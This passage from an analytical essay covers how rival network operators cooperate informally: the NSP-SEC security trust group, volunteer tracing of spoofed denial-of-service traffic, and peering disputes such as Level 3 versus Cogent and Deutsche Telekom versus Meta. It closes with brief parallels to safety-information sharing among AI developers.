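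Meier-Hahn is convincing about emergencies, in which engineers contact each other directly without waiting for an organisation to act. But the same engineers check routes against a registry's database, get to know each other at registry meetings and rely on measurements that registries help to organise. This fits Mathew's view better. Engineers would find it much harder to trust strangers without the records and meetings these organisations provide, even though the organisations don't have to give orders or punish anyone.

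### Conditions for informal cooperation

Rivals are most likely to keep an informal agreement under the eight conditions below. They don't have to meet all eight equally well, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, close monitoring can sustain cooperation between companies that don't expect to deal with each other for long.

1. The rivals expect to go on dealing with one another, with no known end date.
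2. Each of them does better when all cooperate than when all refuse, even after allowing for the help this gives its competitors.
3. No single breach would pay much more than the relationship is worth.
4. The others usually notice a breach.
5. News of a breach reaches other partners, and they are willing to act on it.
6. Penalties start light and grow heavier with repetition, and members can explain and repair a mistake.
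7. Members control who joins, and they know each other well enough to expect cooperation.
8. An organisation that they all accept keeps shared records, brings people together or settles disputes, and leaves room for personal ties.

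## Closed groups in which operators share attack information

An engineer who warns competitors about an attack has to describe it in detail, and an attacker who sees the description can change tactics. Operators therefore often share such warnings in a *trust group*, a closed group of vetted individuals from rival organisations who share security information and act on it. One of the best documented is NSP-SEC, an email list for security engineers at network service providers, which ran from the early 2000s until 2025.

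### Finding the right person at a rival company

According to NANOG's *NSP-SEC Introduction* (2008), a set of recruiting slides, security engineers in September 2002 could not find their counterparts at directly connected networks or at the big Asian providers, so they could not work together to stop large attacks that crossed several networks. Several engineers started NSP-SEC to fix this, and by September 2003 its members were tracing attacks from one provider to the next.

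In a sample message in the slides, an engineer reports an attack on two addresses and lists the networks it is coming from. The engineer has already filtered the traffic, so the attack is "not a big problem". But a filter near the target doesn't stop the traffic at its source, so the engineer asks anyone who is around to trace or filter it on their own network, and adds, "I'll be up for a while". Members also compiled lists of infected computers across the internet and gave each participating provider the entries for its own network.

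The slides' main success story is the response to Slammer, a self-copying program that overloaded networks around the world in January 2003. NSP-SEC members reportedly raised the alarm before the official emergency response teams did, worked out how Slammer spread and found a way to contain it. This is the group's own account, in a document it used to attract members.

The personal contacts soon proved as useful as the list. In August 2003 a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut power to the list's main computer while members were preparing for another such program, Blaster. They could carry on by phone and direct email because NSP-SEC had already put them in touch.

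### Who could join

Membership went to individuals rather than companies, mainly those who could act against an attack. Under NSP-SEC's rules, applicants had to say whether they had the authority to stop attacks on their own network, either by logging into a router or by telling someone else to do it. The list also included some equipment vendors, researchers and members of incident response teams, but no journalists. According to the slides, being a "Security Guru" or coming "from the Government" was not enough.

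New members went through several checks:

1. The applicant sent the moderators a detailed job description, a phone number for any hour of the day, the networks they were responsible for, and references.
2. At least two members had to vouch for the applicant, and at least one of them had to work for a different organisation.
3. If the moderators were satisfied, they sent the applicant's details to the whole list. Members had 48 hours to object privately.
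4. The moderators removed anything that identified the objector and forwarded the objection to the person concerned, who had 72 hours to reply.
5. The moderators made the final decision.

Vouching lets people cooperate with rivals they have never met. *Inter Network Cooperation*, a 2014 training presentation by Kaeo, calls this a chain of trust. If Alder's engineer trusts Birch's engineer, who trusts someone at Cedar, then Alder's engineer can place some trust in the person at Cedar. The trust can vary in strength along the chain. Kaeo also points out that you can trust a colleague completely and still not share incident details they don't need to know.

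Because people change jobs, the moderators also reviewed existing members, every six months according to the slides. Two members had to reapprove each person, at least one from another company, and people under review at the same time could not approve each other. Anyone who failed lost their place but could reapply. These checks would not reliably catch a well-connected member who meant to abuse the list. The slides described the system as "not meant to be perfect", only better than what operators had before.

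### The duty to act

Engineers who only wanted to read were unwelcome. The slides included the warning "If you do not contribute, you get punted off." According to NSP-SEC's rules, silence often meant a member was doing nothing with the information or had no use for it. Suppose Alder's engineer posts the addresses of infected computers on Birch's network. If Birch's engineer replies that the computers are cleaned up, Alder's engineer knows that posting was worth the effort. If Birch's engineer never replies, Alder's engineer can see that Birch is taking help without giving any. Silent readers also increase the risk of a leak without making anyone safer.

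Some members could not post to the list because of national laws or company policies. The rules let them reply privately to the people involved, so the other members could not always tell who was idle.

Kaeo describes several ways to meet the duty to act. An operator can block an attack, a vendor can improve its product, and others can collect more data and share it. People who repeatedly fail to act lose the trust of the group.

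The organisers gave learners a separate list, NSP-SEC-DISCUSS, where they could read without posting. Its members planned ahead, developed new techniques and agreed on how providers should work together. It was open to consultants, researchers and vendors' engineers who did not qualify for the main list. There were also lists in Japanese, Portuguese and Mandarin, and one for working with the police on criminal cases. ASN-SEC, a similar group on the same server, has stricter rules and excludes researchers as well as journalists.

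### Handling labels and the response to leaks

NSP-SEC messages carried the heading "nsp-security Confidential", and members needed the poster's permission to forward them, even within their own company. Members also had to rewrite the information before discussing it there, and using the information for commercial gain was a breach of trust. If Birch's engineer reported that an attack had cut off one of Birch's largest customers, Alder's engineer could block the attack but could not tell Alder's sales team.

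Other groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, which assigns a colour to each piece of information. RED information is only for the named recipients, such as the people at a meeting. Recipients may share AMBER information with colleagues and clients who need to know it, according to *System for classifying sensitive information*, an encyclopedia article. Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* required anyone who wanted to share information more widely than its colour allowed to get the source's explicit permission first. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, replaced that version in August 2022. NSP-SEC's default was close to RED, because even a colleague at the next desk could not normally see a message.

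The labels don't technically prevent anyone who receives an email from forwarding it. Kaeo calls forwarding without permission an immediate breach of trust. NSP-SEC's main penalty was exclusion, and a majority of its moderators could remove a member. Outsiders can't easily tell how often they did.

Leaks also changed what members were willing to post. John Kristoff, who worked for the security company Team Cymru, acknowledged in March 2010 that members had wrongly forwarded or copied a small number of messages. He said people therefore often did really sensitive work in smaller temporary groups or one to one. This limits the damage from a leak, but fewer networks get the most valuable warnings.

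### The 2010 argument over secrecy

Kristoff was replying to Fortaine, who had started an argument about NSP-SEC on NANOG's public mailing list. Fortaine had found an NSP-SEC message on the open web, including its confidentiality notice, and asked why he could read it if it was secret. He accused the group of "Security through Obscurity", or relying on attackers' ignorance for protection.

Kletnieks (2010) explained in *NSP-SEC* how the message got out. A team leader at a national emergency response team had forwarded it to people who could act on it but forgotten to remove the notice. The message was a routine report about infected computers, the kind some lists received dozens of times a day. The leak probably did little harm, but it revealed a conflict between the group's rules. Members had a duty to act on what they learned, and sometimes they could act only by telling someone outside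 the group.

William Pitcock asked whether members had ever considered that "public transparency might not be a bad thing". Hank Nussbacher answered with an invented warning about a new infection. It listed the web page that spread the infection, the addresses it came from and the email account that collected the stolen passwords. He argued that publishing the warning would only prompt the criminal to change them. But George Imburgia replied that all of these details would help him set the filters on his own network.

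Publication would help every network outside the group, but perhaps only until the criminal moved to a new web page and email account, which takes little time or money. Secrecy gives members time to shut down the operation while the details are still correct, but leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime. The case for secrecy is strongest when members use that time to act, which is another reason for a group to exclude people who only read.

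Justin Streiner gave further reasons for secrecy. People who share sensitive information need to know it will reach someone who can and will use it. Releasing it could also expose a confidential source or make a method of gathering evidence useless, and some engineers have signed confidentiality agreements with their employers. Patrick Gilmore wrote that "Secrecy sucks", but that anyone in favour of publishing everything had never tried to shut down a network of infected computers. He added that most of the work was dull, and that people who did it sometimes paid for it themselves and risked lawsuits from spammers.

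Pitcock replied that his real complaint was about access, because newcomers found it almost impossible to meet trusted people. He asked how a 15-year-old who discovered how to take over Cisco's latest router software would know whom to tell. Nussbacher pointed out that a web search would lead to Cisco's security contacts. Gadi Evron agreed, and advised newcomers who wanted to join closed groups to be useful on open lists, deal with problems on their own networks promptly and "drink beer with people" at conferences. Evron's advice works best for people who can afford to travel to conferences, and would be less useful to the engineers in Africa and Latin America who told Meier-Hahn that they felt like outsiders.

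As a compromise, Adam Stasiniewicz suggested that operators handle live attacks in private but open new technologies and long-term plans to public scrutiny. A year later, Michael O'Connor proposed another compromise for a closed list on software security, in a discussion archived by Openwall (2011). The list would publish its messages after about a month, once the flaws discussed were no longer secret, so that outsiders could see how members had reached their decisions. Otherwise, he warned, "miscreants will get around to publishing it for us". Delayed publication makes a group more accountable, but it comes too late to help a network already under attack.

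O'Connor's warning about old messages was reasonable. McIntyre (2013), in *[Off-Topic] Old mails?*, quotes a message with NSP-SEC's confidential heading, and anyone can now read it on the list's old server. It only discusses a problem with old emails reappearing, and it is unclear whether someone made the page public on purpose.

### How NSP-SEC ended

NSP-SEC closed because it ran out of volunteers. Many members were retiring and nobody had time to run the list, according to the farewell message that Barry Greene, a longtime member, sent to it in January 2025. John Fraizer quoted the message in *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists* (Weaver, 2025), a NANOG discussion. Greene added there that most of the old members had moved to other groups with more effective tools, where they shared RED and AMBER information.

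Greene pointed newcomers to NetSec, a group within FIRST. FIRST's board approved it in August 2022, and people can take part without belonging to FIRST, according to the Internet Society's *Welcoming the New FIRST NetSec Special Interest Group*. A presentation from FIRST lists two video calls a month, a chat channel and a mailing list, with topics that include tracing attacks. Having a formal organisation behind it may help NetSec survive its founders' retirement.

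### Why forged addresses are a hard case

Members of a trust group who help others can usually expect help in return. But a network that stops its customers from *spoofing* protects other people and gets almost nothing back. Spoofing means forging the sender's address on a packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet.

Attackers use spoofing in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it can no longer serve its users. In a *reflected* attack, the attacker sends requests to ordinary servers and forges the target's address as the sender's, so the servers reply to the target. The replies can be far larger than the requests. *Peer(ing) Pressure* (Collier and Clayton, 2024) gives the example of a 76-byte request to a time server that produces a 46,800-byte reply, more than 600 times as large. An attacker who sends 1,000 Mbps of such requests could in principle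 hit the target with 500,000 Mbps.

The best place to stop this is the network where the forged packets start. Alder knows which addresses it has assigned to its customers, and can discard any outgoing packet with a different source address. In 1998 Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie asked all networks to do this in an internet standard. But if Alder does, it pays for the work and is still exposed to forged packets from every network that doesn't. The victims it protects are usually strangers who cannot return the favour. A hosting company that rents out servers may lose money by filtering, because some of its customers want to spoof. One engineer told Collier and Clayton that certain hosts knowingly allow spoofing and possibly charge extra for it. The carriers in between earn money from the additional traffic.

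AI developers could face a similar problem whenever one company pays to investigate and disclose a danger that mainly threatens other companies or the public.

Many providers did install filters after 1998, but a 2005 study by Robert Beverly and Steven Bauer estimated that about a quarter of networks still allowed spoofing, and many others blocked only some of it. Their Spoofer Project relied on volunteers to test their own networks. In 2012 Greene put the work at 80% complete, but a 2013 analysis of the Spoofer Project's results found no clear trend. In 2021 Tianxiang Dai and Haya Shulman scanned the whole internet instead of relying on volunteers, and found 63,522 networks where some spoofing was possible. In a typical country, these made up more than three-quarters of networks. The scan counted a network even if only a small part of it was open, so the higher figure doesn't show that spoofing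 had tripled since 2005.

Some defenders tried to fix the servers that attackers bounce traffic off. Over six years, German providers cut the number of several common types of these servers by 75% or more. But an attack may need fewer than a hundred of them, so almost all must be fixed before victims notice a difference.

Pressure from a single large company did not work either. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, reported forged traffic to the carriers that delivered it. Some refused to act. Others blocked forged packets only if they were headed to Google, which left everyone else exposed and deprived Google of evidence. A few well-meaning engineers offered to cut off all their traffic to Google, which would have left their own customers without its services. Google could have threatened to disconnect the carriers, but it did not want to look like a bully.

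### The weekly list

Menscher proposed another approach at a NANOG meeting in June 2019. Large networks keep sampled records of the traffic that crosses them, and an operator can use these to trace forged packets back towards their source. The address on the packet is false, but Alder's records show which neighbouring network handed it over. Alder asks that neighbour to check its own records for the next network back, and the process repeats until someone finds the customer who is sending the packets. This works only if rival companies answer each other's questions.

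The idea attracted little interest until the summer of 2020, when extortionists attacked banks and stock exchanges around the world, and New Zealand's exchange had to suspend trading on several days. That August, Greene discussed the problem with Richard Clayton, a Cambridge academic who ran sensors that recorded reflected attacks. Regular tracing began in April 2021 in a private chat channel.

Soon after midnight UTC each Monday, Clayton posted a short list of recent attacks that had used any of six common types of server. For each type, he chose the two attacks with the most packets and the fastest attack. He looked only at the previous four days, because some networks might delete their records after a week. Volunteers at competing companies then searched their records and asked their neighbours to do the same. The organisers wanted about half an hour a week from each operator.

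The fixed method of selection also dealt with a commercial worry. If Google or Amazon had chosen the attacks, others might have suspected them of getting free help for their own customers. Clayton worked for neither company, and his criteria did not depend on who the victim was.

The organisers kept the scheme quiet at first. The FBI had traced an attack during the extortion campaign, and the organisers did not want criminals to learn how easily investigators could find them. The organisers told more people once it became clear that the police would not use the method regularly.

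They also needed protection from the volunteers' own employers. In a NANOG discussion in July 2010, Roland Dobbins had put legal and antitrust concerns, "both real and imagined", ahead of trust among the obstacles to security cooperation. A company's lawyers might order an engineer to reveal what rivals had disclosed in confidence. The organisers therefore ran the scheme under M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse and has confidentiality rules, so that an engineer could refer the lawyers to the association. The rules made it easier for engineers to refuse a manager's request, though they would not override a court order.

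### The work behind the tracing

The weekly list mattered less than the people who followed it up. Many engineers joined the channel to show support but could see only a small part of the internet and often lacked the skills to trace an attack. Large carriers were willing to help but committed few resources.

Tom Scholl, an engineer at Amazon, did much of the work. He produced his own reports of every network he could find that was sending forged traffic to Amazon, and kept contacting the operators until they acted. Some operators already knew about the problem and were working with their customers to fix it. Others needed pictures to understand what spoofing was. A few insisted that the packets could not be theirs because the addresses on them belonged to someone else, even though spoofing means sending packets with someone else's address.

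Confidentiality slowed the investigation, because operators were reluctant to name a customer to someone they did not know. Sometimes another neighbour of the same network had already identified the customer, so the investigators could tell the hesitant operator where to look. The investigators also rented servers from suspected hosting companies to test whether those servers could send forged packets.

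One particularly clear success in Collier and Clayton's interviews came in February 2022, when a Russian carrier stopped forged traffic from a hosting company used by several *booters*, services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The booters immediately lost much of their power and said so publicly. Attackers recommend hosts to each other and tend to gather at the same few, so closing one host can disrupt many attackers.

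### Fewer reflected attacks, more direct ones

NETSCOUT, a company that protects businesses from denial-of-service attacks, has data from more than 400 of its customers' networks. Reflected attacks fell from about half of the attacks it recorded to about a third. The rest were direct attacks, in which the attacker's machines send traffic straight to the target.

The reflected share of attacks can fall even if the number of reflected attacks doesn't. If a network sees 500 reflected and 500 direct attacks a day, and direct attacks double to 1,000, the reflected share falls from a half to a third. Collier and Clayton conclude from NETSCOUT's daily counts that spoofing is "much reduced", but they acknowledge that direct attacks kept rising, which makes the effect on attacks overall ambiguous. Some attackers may have switched from reflected to direct attacks.

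It is also hard to prove that the tracing caused the decline. There are no data on which networks installed filters or when, and there probably never will be, because that information is commercially confidential. Clayton helped run the scheme he and Collier were evaluating, and the three people they interviewed, Greene, Menscher and Scholl, were its other leading figures. The Russian case is better evidence of cause and effect, because the booters complained as soon as the carrier acted, but it is a single case.

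The problem had certainly not gone away. NANOG (2025) was still receiving the Spoofer Project's monthly reports in September 2025.

### Professional reputation and company interest

Collier and Clayton credit much of the scheme's success to engineers' concern for their standing with one another. Most of the companies had little commercial reason to act, but their engineers arranged peering through personal contacts and wanted to be seen as competent and as "one of the good guys". Many had known each other since the 1990s, and nobody wanted to meet old colleagues for a beer after a conference while their own network was on that week's list. This pressure could also reach offending networks where Scholl knew no one, because one of his peers probably knew someone there.

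The scheme combined embarrassment with a small, specific task every week and people who would teach others how to do it. Embarrassment alone was not enough. The 1998 standard had also appealed to professional pride, and progress had stalled for years.

Company interest may explain more than Collier and Clayton's account suggests. They note that Amazon and Google were much bigger targets for these attacks than the carriers, so both companies had good reason to let their engineers spend time on the problem. Scholl could also go through the staff who managed Amazon's account when a carrier that Amazon paid ignored his complaints. Reputation matters more in explaining why unpaid peers cooperated. Scholl never threatened to disconnect any of them, and described his job as being able to "influence without having authority".

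People often join such efforts for mixed motives. From late 2008, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet domain names worked together against Conficker, a malicious program that had infected millions of computers. Every day it generated 250 new domain names through which its author could send it instructions, and the group had to block all of them. Participants later said they had joined out of altruism, for publicity, to make money from the data, and because they worried about being left out.

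The anti-spoofing effort depends on a fairly small group of engineers, many of them near the end of their careers. Collier and Clayton warn that the profession has recruited few younger people. Members of the tracing scheme have made a bingo card of the most inept replies they get from networks and are now using it to plan training for their successors.

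## Disputes in which networks cut each other off

Google could have disconnected the carriers that delivered forged traffic, but it did not. Engineers call ending a peering connection with another network *de-peering*. It is normally the harshest penalty an operator can impose on a peer, but in the best-known cases, companies used it in disputes over who should pay.

De-peering between small networks rarely cuts anyone off, because their traffic can go back to transit. The danger is greater between large carriers that don't buy transit to reach each other.

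### Level 3 and Cogent, 2005

Level 3 and Cogent were American carriers that sold transit to other networks and peered with each other, exchanging traffic without payment. Their other peers would not carry traffic between them, because an operator announces only its own customers' routes to a peer. If the direct links went down, one of the two would have to pay a third carrier to reach the other.

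The norm at issue was that unpaid peering should benefit both sides about equally. In a statement reproduced in Light Reading's *The carrier explains its decision to drop its peering relationship with Cogent* (2005), Level 3 complained that Cogent sent it far more traffic than it received in return, and that carrying this traffic was expensive. According to Lippard's *Level 3 depeers Cogent* (2005), Cogent replied that the traffic was balanced. Lippard also mentions that Level 3 may have had another motive, since Cogent was cutting its transit prices and taking customers from the networks it peered with.

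Level 3 kept to its contract, which allowed it to leave on 60 days' notice. It said that it wrote to Cogent on 18 July and 31 August and then offered to discuss other commercial terms, and that Cogent refused. In *D(3)peered*, written for the monitoring company Renesys, Popescu and Underwood (2005) reconstructed the events from routing data. They report that both companies told their sales departments about the coming break but not their customers. In mid-August Cogent began a big sales campaign that mentioned the expected date.

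Level 3 disconnected Cogent on the morning of 5 October. Customers with a second provider could still reach everyone, but an office connected only through Cogent could no longer reach a website connected only through Level 3. Both could still reach most of the internet. Popescu and Underwood counted about 2,300 blocks of addresses that depended entirely on Cogent and about 5,100 that depended entirely on Level 3, together 4.3% of the blocks in the global routing table. The New York State court system was on Cogent's side of the split, and the *Washington Post* and the US Department of Health and Human Services were on Level 3's.

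Other operators restored some of the lost connections. AOL, for example, gave the cable provider Road Runner a new path to Cogent, which reconnected 761 of Level 3's blocks. But only about a quarter of the isolated blocks on Level 3's side, and 142 of those on Cogent's, were reconnected during the break.

Cogent left its own side of the links switched on. In a notice that one of its customers forwarded to NANOG (2005), it announced a special offer for Level 3 customers who had no other provider. It also said it would discuss peering "anytime, anywhere" once traffic was flowing again, according to Light Reading (2005). Level 3 reconnected on 7 October, after about 57 hours. It said it was doing so for the sake of internet users, blamed Cogent for failing to warn users, and set a new deadline of 9 November.

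The two companies settled on 28 October. Light Reading's *Level 3, Cogent Kiss & Peer Up* (2005) reports that they kept peering without payment but added commitments on the volume and balance of traffic, a penalty for uncorrected imbalances, and a notice period before any future break. Level 3 therefore gained written limits on how one-sided the traffic could become. Its chief executive, Jim Crowe, apologised to both companies' customers.

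### Netflix and Comcast, 2014

Companies can also let a connection deteriorate without ending it. When traffic grows and nobody pays for more capacity, the links fill up in the evening and data arrives late or gets lost. In late 2013 this happened to Netflix films sent to subscribers of Comcast, the largest home internet provider in the United States.

Netflix and Comcast disagreed about who should pay for the traffic that Comcast's subscribers requested. Netflix argued that the subscribers had already paid Comcast to deliver whatever they chose to watch. Comcast argued that a company sending far more data than it received was not a peer in the usual sense, and should pay Comcast for delivery as it had always paid other companies.

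The quarrel grew out of a change in how Netflix distributed its films. Netflix had relied on specialist delivery companies, but in June 2012 it launched its own network, Open Connect, and offered home internet providers free direct connections or free servers to install inside their networks. Comcast did not accept, and Netflix kept sending its films through carriers such as Cogent and Level 3, whose links into Comcast became congested.

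Netflix reported that the average speed of its streams on Comcast fell 27%, from 2.07 Mbps in October 2013 to 1.51 Mbps in January 2014. Comcast subscribers could still use Netflix, but they got worse pictures and more interruptions. The congestion also degraded other traffic on the same links. Netflix accused Comcast of letting the links fill up to force a payment, and Comcast answered that Netflix had chosen crowded routes.

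On 23 February 2014, Netflix and Comcast announced a multi-year agreement to connect directly. Netflix would pay Comcast, though neither side disclosed how much. By March, Netflix's average speed on Comcast's network had risen to about 2.5 Mbps. This quick recovery suggests that the bottleneck was where the networks met rather than in the lines to people's homes, but it doesn't settle who should have paid to remove the bottleneck. In March, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, complained publicly that big providers could charge such tolls because they controlled access to their subscribers. Netflix nevertheless signed similar deals with Verizon, AT&T and Time Warner Cable that year.

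### Deutsche Telekom and Meta, 2024

Meta paid Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, for private links between their networks. From 2010 Meta sent nearly all its traffic for Telekom's customers over these links. It used 24 of them at seven locations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *What is a fair share of cost between network operators and peering*. The price was around €5.8 million a year, according to Mobile Europe's *Deutsche Telekom wins Meta IP transit case*. Meta reportedly asked for a 40% discount and Telekom offered 16%.

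Meta ended the contract in 2020 but kept using the links. It told Telekom that it would use them for free, under the industry norm of unpaid peering. Telekom replied that it would carry the traffic only for payment, and kept sending monthly invoices. Meta did not pay, and Telekom sued Edge Network Services, the Meta subsidiary that ran the connections.

On 14 May 2024 the regional court in Cologne, Landgericht Köln (2024), ordered Edge to pay more than €20 million. The court treated Telekom's letter as an offer of a paid contract, and Edge's continued use of the links as acceptance. Edge could have disconnected, but it "had not pulled the cable". The judges also held that even unpaid use of private links by mutual consent rests on a contract, though that contract may not need any particular form.

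That ruling matters for handshake agreements because Meta was appealing to a real custom. Meta's *Why We’re Having to End Our Direct Peering Relationship With Deutsche Telekom* (2024) describes unpaid connections with thousands of telecoms providers as "the accepted global standard". But Telekom had rejected that standard in writing, and the court gave more weight to what the two companies had written and done than to usual industry practice. AI developers that relied on an unwritten custom could have the same problem if one of them openly rejected it.

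In September 2024 Meta ended its direct connection with Deutsche Telekom and began sending its traffic through a transit provider. Van Schewick (*A Deutsche Telekom Shakedown*, 2024) asked whether Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp would "slow to a crawl". Meta reported no outage when it announced the switch, and Telekom said it had expanded the transit provider's capacity to take the traffic, according to Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom Comments on Traffic Routing Dispute with Meta* (2024).

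Meta may not have saved any money. Streaming Media Blog's *What Many Are Getting Wrong in the Meta and Deutsche Telekom Peering* (2024) notes that Meta did not say how Telekom's fees compared with the price of transit. The disputed fee was tiny compared with the more than €27 billion Meta says it invested in digital infrastructure in 2022. Meta was probably more worried that other providers would ask for payment too, and it warned in its announcement of "a dangerous global precedent".

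Edge lost its appeal in Düsseldorf on 10 February 2026. *Meta unit loses appeal against Deutsche Telekom over network services* (Murray, 2026) reports that the court awarded Telekom about €30 million for the period from March 2021 to August 2024. Edge had repeatedly said that it did not want a paid contract, but the judges gave more weight to its conduct. They did not allow a further appeal, although Edge had a month to challenge that decision before Germany's federal court of justice.

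Telekom's dispute with Cloudflare followed a similar course, but without a lawsuit. Cloudflare wanted unpaid peering, and Telekom demanded payment because the traffic was one-sided. The companies had little direct capacity between them, so some data for Telekom's customers travelled through London or New York, and Hesse reports delays and lost data. Their partnership of September 2026 ended the dispute. Ernicke notes in *Weniger Umwege im Netz* that they have not disclosed the commercial terms of the direct connection or described it as unpaid peering, so it isn't clear which of them gave way on payment.

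### Why the agreements broke down

One-sided traffic was part of the argument in all these cases. Suppose two networks, Alder and Birch, each send the other 4,000 Mbps. A video company then moves its servers to Alder's network, and Alder's traffic to Birch rises to 12,000 Mbps. Birch now receives three times as much as it sends, and may have to carry the extra data a long way. But Birch's subscribers asked for the videos and pay Birch to deliver them, so either company can use the same figures to support its case.

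Some peering agreements try to prevent this argument by limiting traffic in one direction to twice the traffic in the other. Hannigan and Snijders explain that the limit made sense when websites ran from a few central places and each network handed data over at the nearest link, because the receiving network then carried the data most of the way. They doubt it still makes sense now that content companies keep copies of popular material close to its users. Companies that profit from such a rule can keep insisting on it after it has lost its justification.

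The imbalance usually followed a change in one company's business. Netflix began delivering its own films, and Meta wanted to stop paying for links it had bought for a decade. Cogent was selling transit at prices that threatened its peers. In each case the connection worked much as before, but at least one company no longer thought the old terms were fair.

A company can press its demand harder if the other side has no alternative. Level 3 and Cogent needed each other about equally and ended up peering without payment. Comcast controlled the only route to its subscribers, so Netflix could change carriers but could not avoid Comcast. During Cogent's quarrel with Sprint in 2008, the blog Telecom Ramblings wrote that peering terms depend on relative benefit and on power, and that most peering wars begin when one side thinks it has the power to change the terms.

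The German courts did not think Telekom held all the power over Meta. Telekom's customers expected Facebook and WhatsApp to work well, so the two companies depended on each other. A smaller company has much less protection. *Telekom annual general meeting 2026* (epicenter.works, 2026) says that affected companies are afraid to complain publicly because they may face higher costs or lose their connection to 40% of the German market. epicenter.works, a digital rights group, is campaigning against Telekom and does not name the companies. If its claim is right, the public record is missing many disputes in which the weaker side paid.

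It is harder to show that managers caused these breaks by overruling their engineers. Level 3 made its decision after a six-month review of whether its peering agreements were still worthwhile, which sounds commercial. But Hunter Newby of telx, which housed connections between networks, suspected that Crowe had not understood what was happening, and told Light Reading that events would have gone differently if Crowe had known the likely consequences. If Newby was right, the problem was that Level 3's leadership gave the matter too little attention.

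Personal ties give engineers a reason to be less aggressive. Meier-Hahn found that friendships could keep people from competing fully with acquaintances, and that in smaller companies a single engineer may make all the peering decisions. Hannigan and Snijders say that lawyers and accountants now also take part at large companies. Engineers' goodwill probably counts for less there, although none of the accounts of these disputes describes an engineer who wanted to keep the connection and was overruled.

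### A penalty that also hurts the company imposing it

When Level 3 disconnected from Cogent, it isolated more than twice as many address blocks belonging to its own customers as to Cogent's. Cogent was the smaller network, so it had a larger share of its blocks isolated, between 16% and 21% compared with about 10% for Level 3. Level 3 could not harm Cogent by cutting it off without also harming thousands of its own paying customers.

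Customers did not always blame the company that had cut the connection. The customer who forwarded Cogent's notice had already told his accounts department to stop paying Cogent's invoices. Vixie (2005), in *Cogent/Level 3 depeering*, argued that any provider likely to get into a peering dispute was a reliability risk, whichever side disconnected the other. He passed on the advice that a customer who could afford only one connection should buy it from a middle-sized provider, because such a provider buys transit and stays connected to both sides of any dispute.

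Disconnection is also hard to use as a light first penalty, which small fines provided in the Japanese villages Ostrom described. A network can instead refuse to enlarge a crowded link, as in the Netflix case, but this also harms both companies' customers. An operator that expects its opponent to suffer too may wait for it to give in. "Whichever one blinks first loses," an engineer wrote on the NANOG list in 2005, adding that Cogent had already used this tactic successfully against one carrier and unsuccessfully against another.

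Reputation usually helps keep agreements in force, but it can prolong a fight like this. Telecom Ramblings argued that Cogent was smaller than its opponents and that it feared others would see it as an easy target if it gave in once. Cogent therefore had reason to accept losses greater than the dispute itself was worth.

Sprint gave Cogent a trial connection in 2006, and said afterwards that Cogent had not exchanged enough traffic to qualify for unpaid peering. Sprint wanted payment, did not get it, and filed a lawsuit in Virginia on 2 September 2008, according to a news report posted to NANOG. It cut the connection on 30 October. In NANOG's *Why do some companies get depeered and some don't?* (2008), an engineer at a site that had only Cogent reported that he could not reach the websites of Sprint or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. Sprint restored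 the connection on 2 November but called this temporary. Security and the Net's *Sprint and Cogent reconnect, but for how long?* (2008) concluded that Sprint had lost a "game of chicken" and would continue the dispute in court.

Cogent's split with another American carrier, Hurricane Electric, over IPv6, the newer and much larger system of internet addresses, has lasted far longer. Hurricane Electric wanted to exchange IPv6 traffic directly and without payment, and Cogent refused. At a NANOG meeting in October 2009, Hurricane Electric brought a cake with a request for peering written in icing. Neither side would pay a third carrier to connect them, and more than a decade later customers who had only Cogent still couldn't use IPv6 to reach customers who had only Hurricane Electric.

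Most people never noticed the split, because their devices can fall back on the older address system, where the two networks have a path to each other. This probably explains why it could last so long, and it suggests that breaches that cause little visible harm may be the hardest to end. The breaks of 2005 and 2008 ended within days because customers were complaining, but few people had a reason to complain about this one.

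Meier-Hahn's interviewees said that de-peering happens less often than the public debate suggests. They were in a good position to know, but nobody has published a count that could confirm it. Disputes between big carriers attract attention because websites stop working. Level 3 said in 2005 that it had reviewed its peering with many other companies "with little or no disruption", because those companies had agreed to new terms or found another route. Some peering connections therefore end without the public hearing about it, and the famous cases are a poor guide to how often de-peering happens.

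### What regulators and courts have done

Customers asked for government help during the 2005 dispute, but American lawmakers and regulators had taken no substantive action by the time the connection was restored (Charny, 2005, *Clash Between Internet Networks Leads to Plea for Federal Help*). Edward Markey, a congressman on the House telecoms subcommittee, said the FCC "must be prepared to take steps" to protect service (Charny, 2005, *Cogent-Level 3 Peering Spat Ends—for Now*). Level 3 reconnected that same week. It may have feared regulation, but customers' anger was a sufficient reason to reconnect.

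The FCC became more active after the Netflix dispute. In 2015 it gave itself the power to hear complaints, case by case, about connections between home internet providers and other networks, but it did not ban fees. The following year it approved a merger involving Charter, another large cable company, on the condition that Charter offer unpaid connections for seven years. The FCC gave up its power to hear complaints in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck down the Charter condition in 2020. The FCC tried to restore its power in 2024, but another appeals court rejected that in January 2025.

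The German courts settled the payment dispute between Meta and Telekom but did not restore their direct connection. The appeal ruling came nearly six years after Meta terminated the contract, and Meta had stopped using the direct links long before the ruling. The Düsseldorf court treated Meta's switch to transit as evidence that Meta had an alternative and that Telekom had not abused its position. Steptoe's lawyers describe the ruling as an application of ordinary contract law rather than a decision about who should pay for networks. A company that wants free peering now has good reason to disconnect as soon as a paid contract ends, since staying connected while it negotiates could be expensive.

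The German telecoms regulator may yet go further. In 2025 van Schewick, epicenter.works and two other groups filed a complaint on behalf of three customers, accusing Telekom of creating "artificial bottlenecks" at the entrances to its network, as Heise's *Net neutrality* reports. Bundesnetzagentur's *Net Neutrality in Germany* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026, reports that the regulator was still examining the complaint. Under European guidelines, the regulator can act if a provider's connection practices limit what internet users can reach, but it has to judge each case separately.

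Telekom also wants new rules, for the opposite reason. In *Cologne Regional Court Rules*, Telekom executive Kopf argues that winning in court is not enough and that Europe needs regulation. The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Networks Act, published in January 2026, would not require content companies to help pay for networks. It includes voluntary conciliation, and Steptoe's lawyers think another provision could eventually let national regulators set the price of a connection.

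## What competing AI developers share today

Frontier developers share safety information mainly under a written agreement, which the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. They therefore do not rely only on an unwritten custom like the one Meta appealed to in Cologne. Staff at rival companies also deal with one another directly, but the rules for that contact are much less clear.

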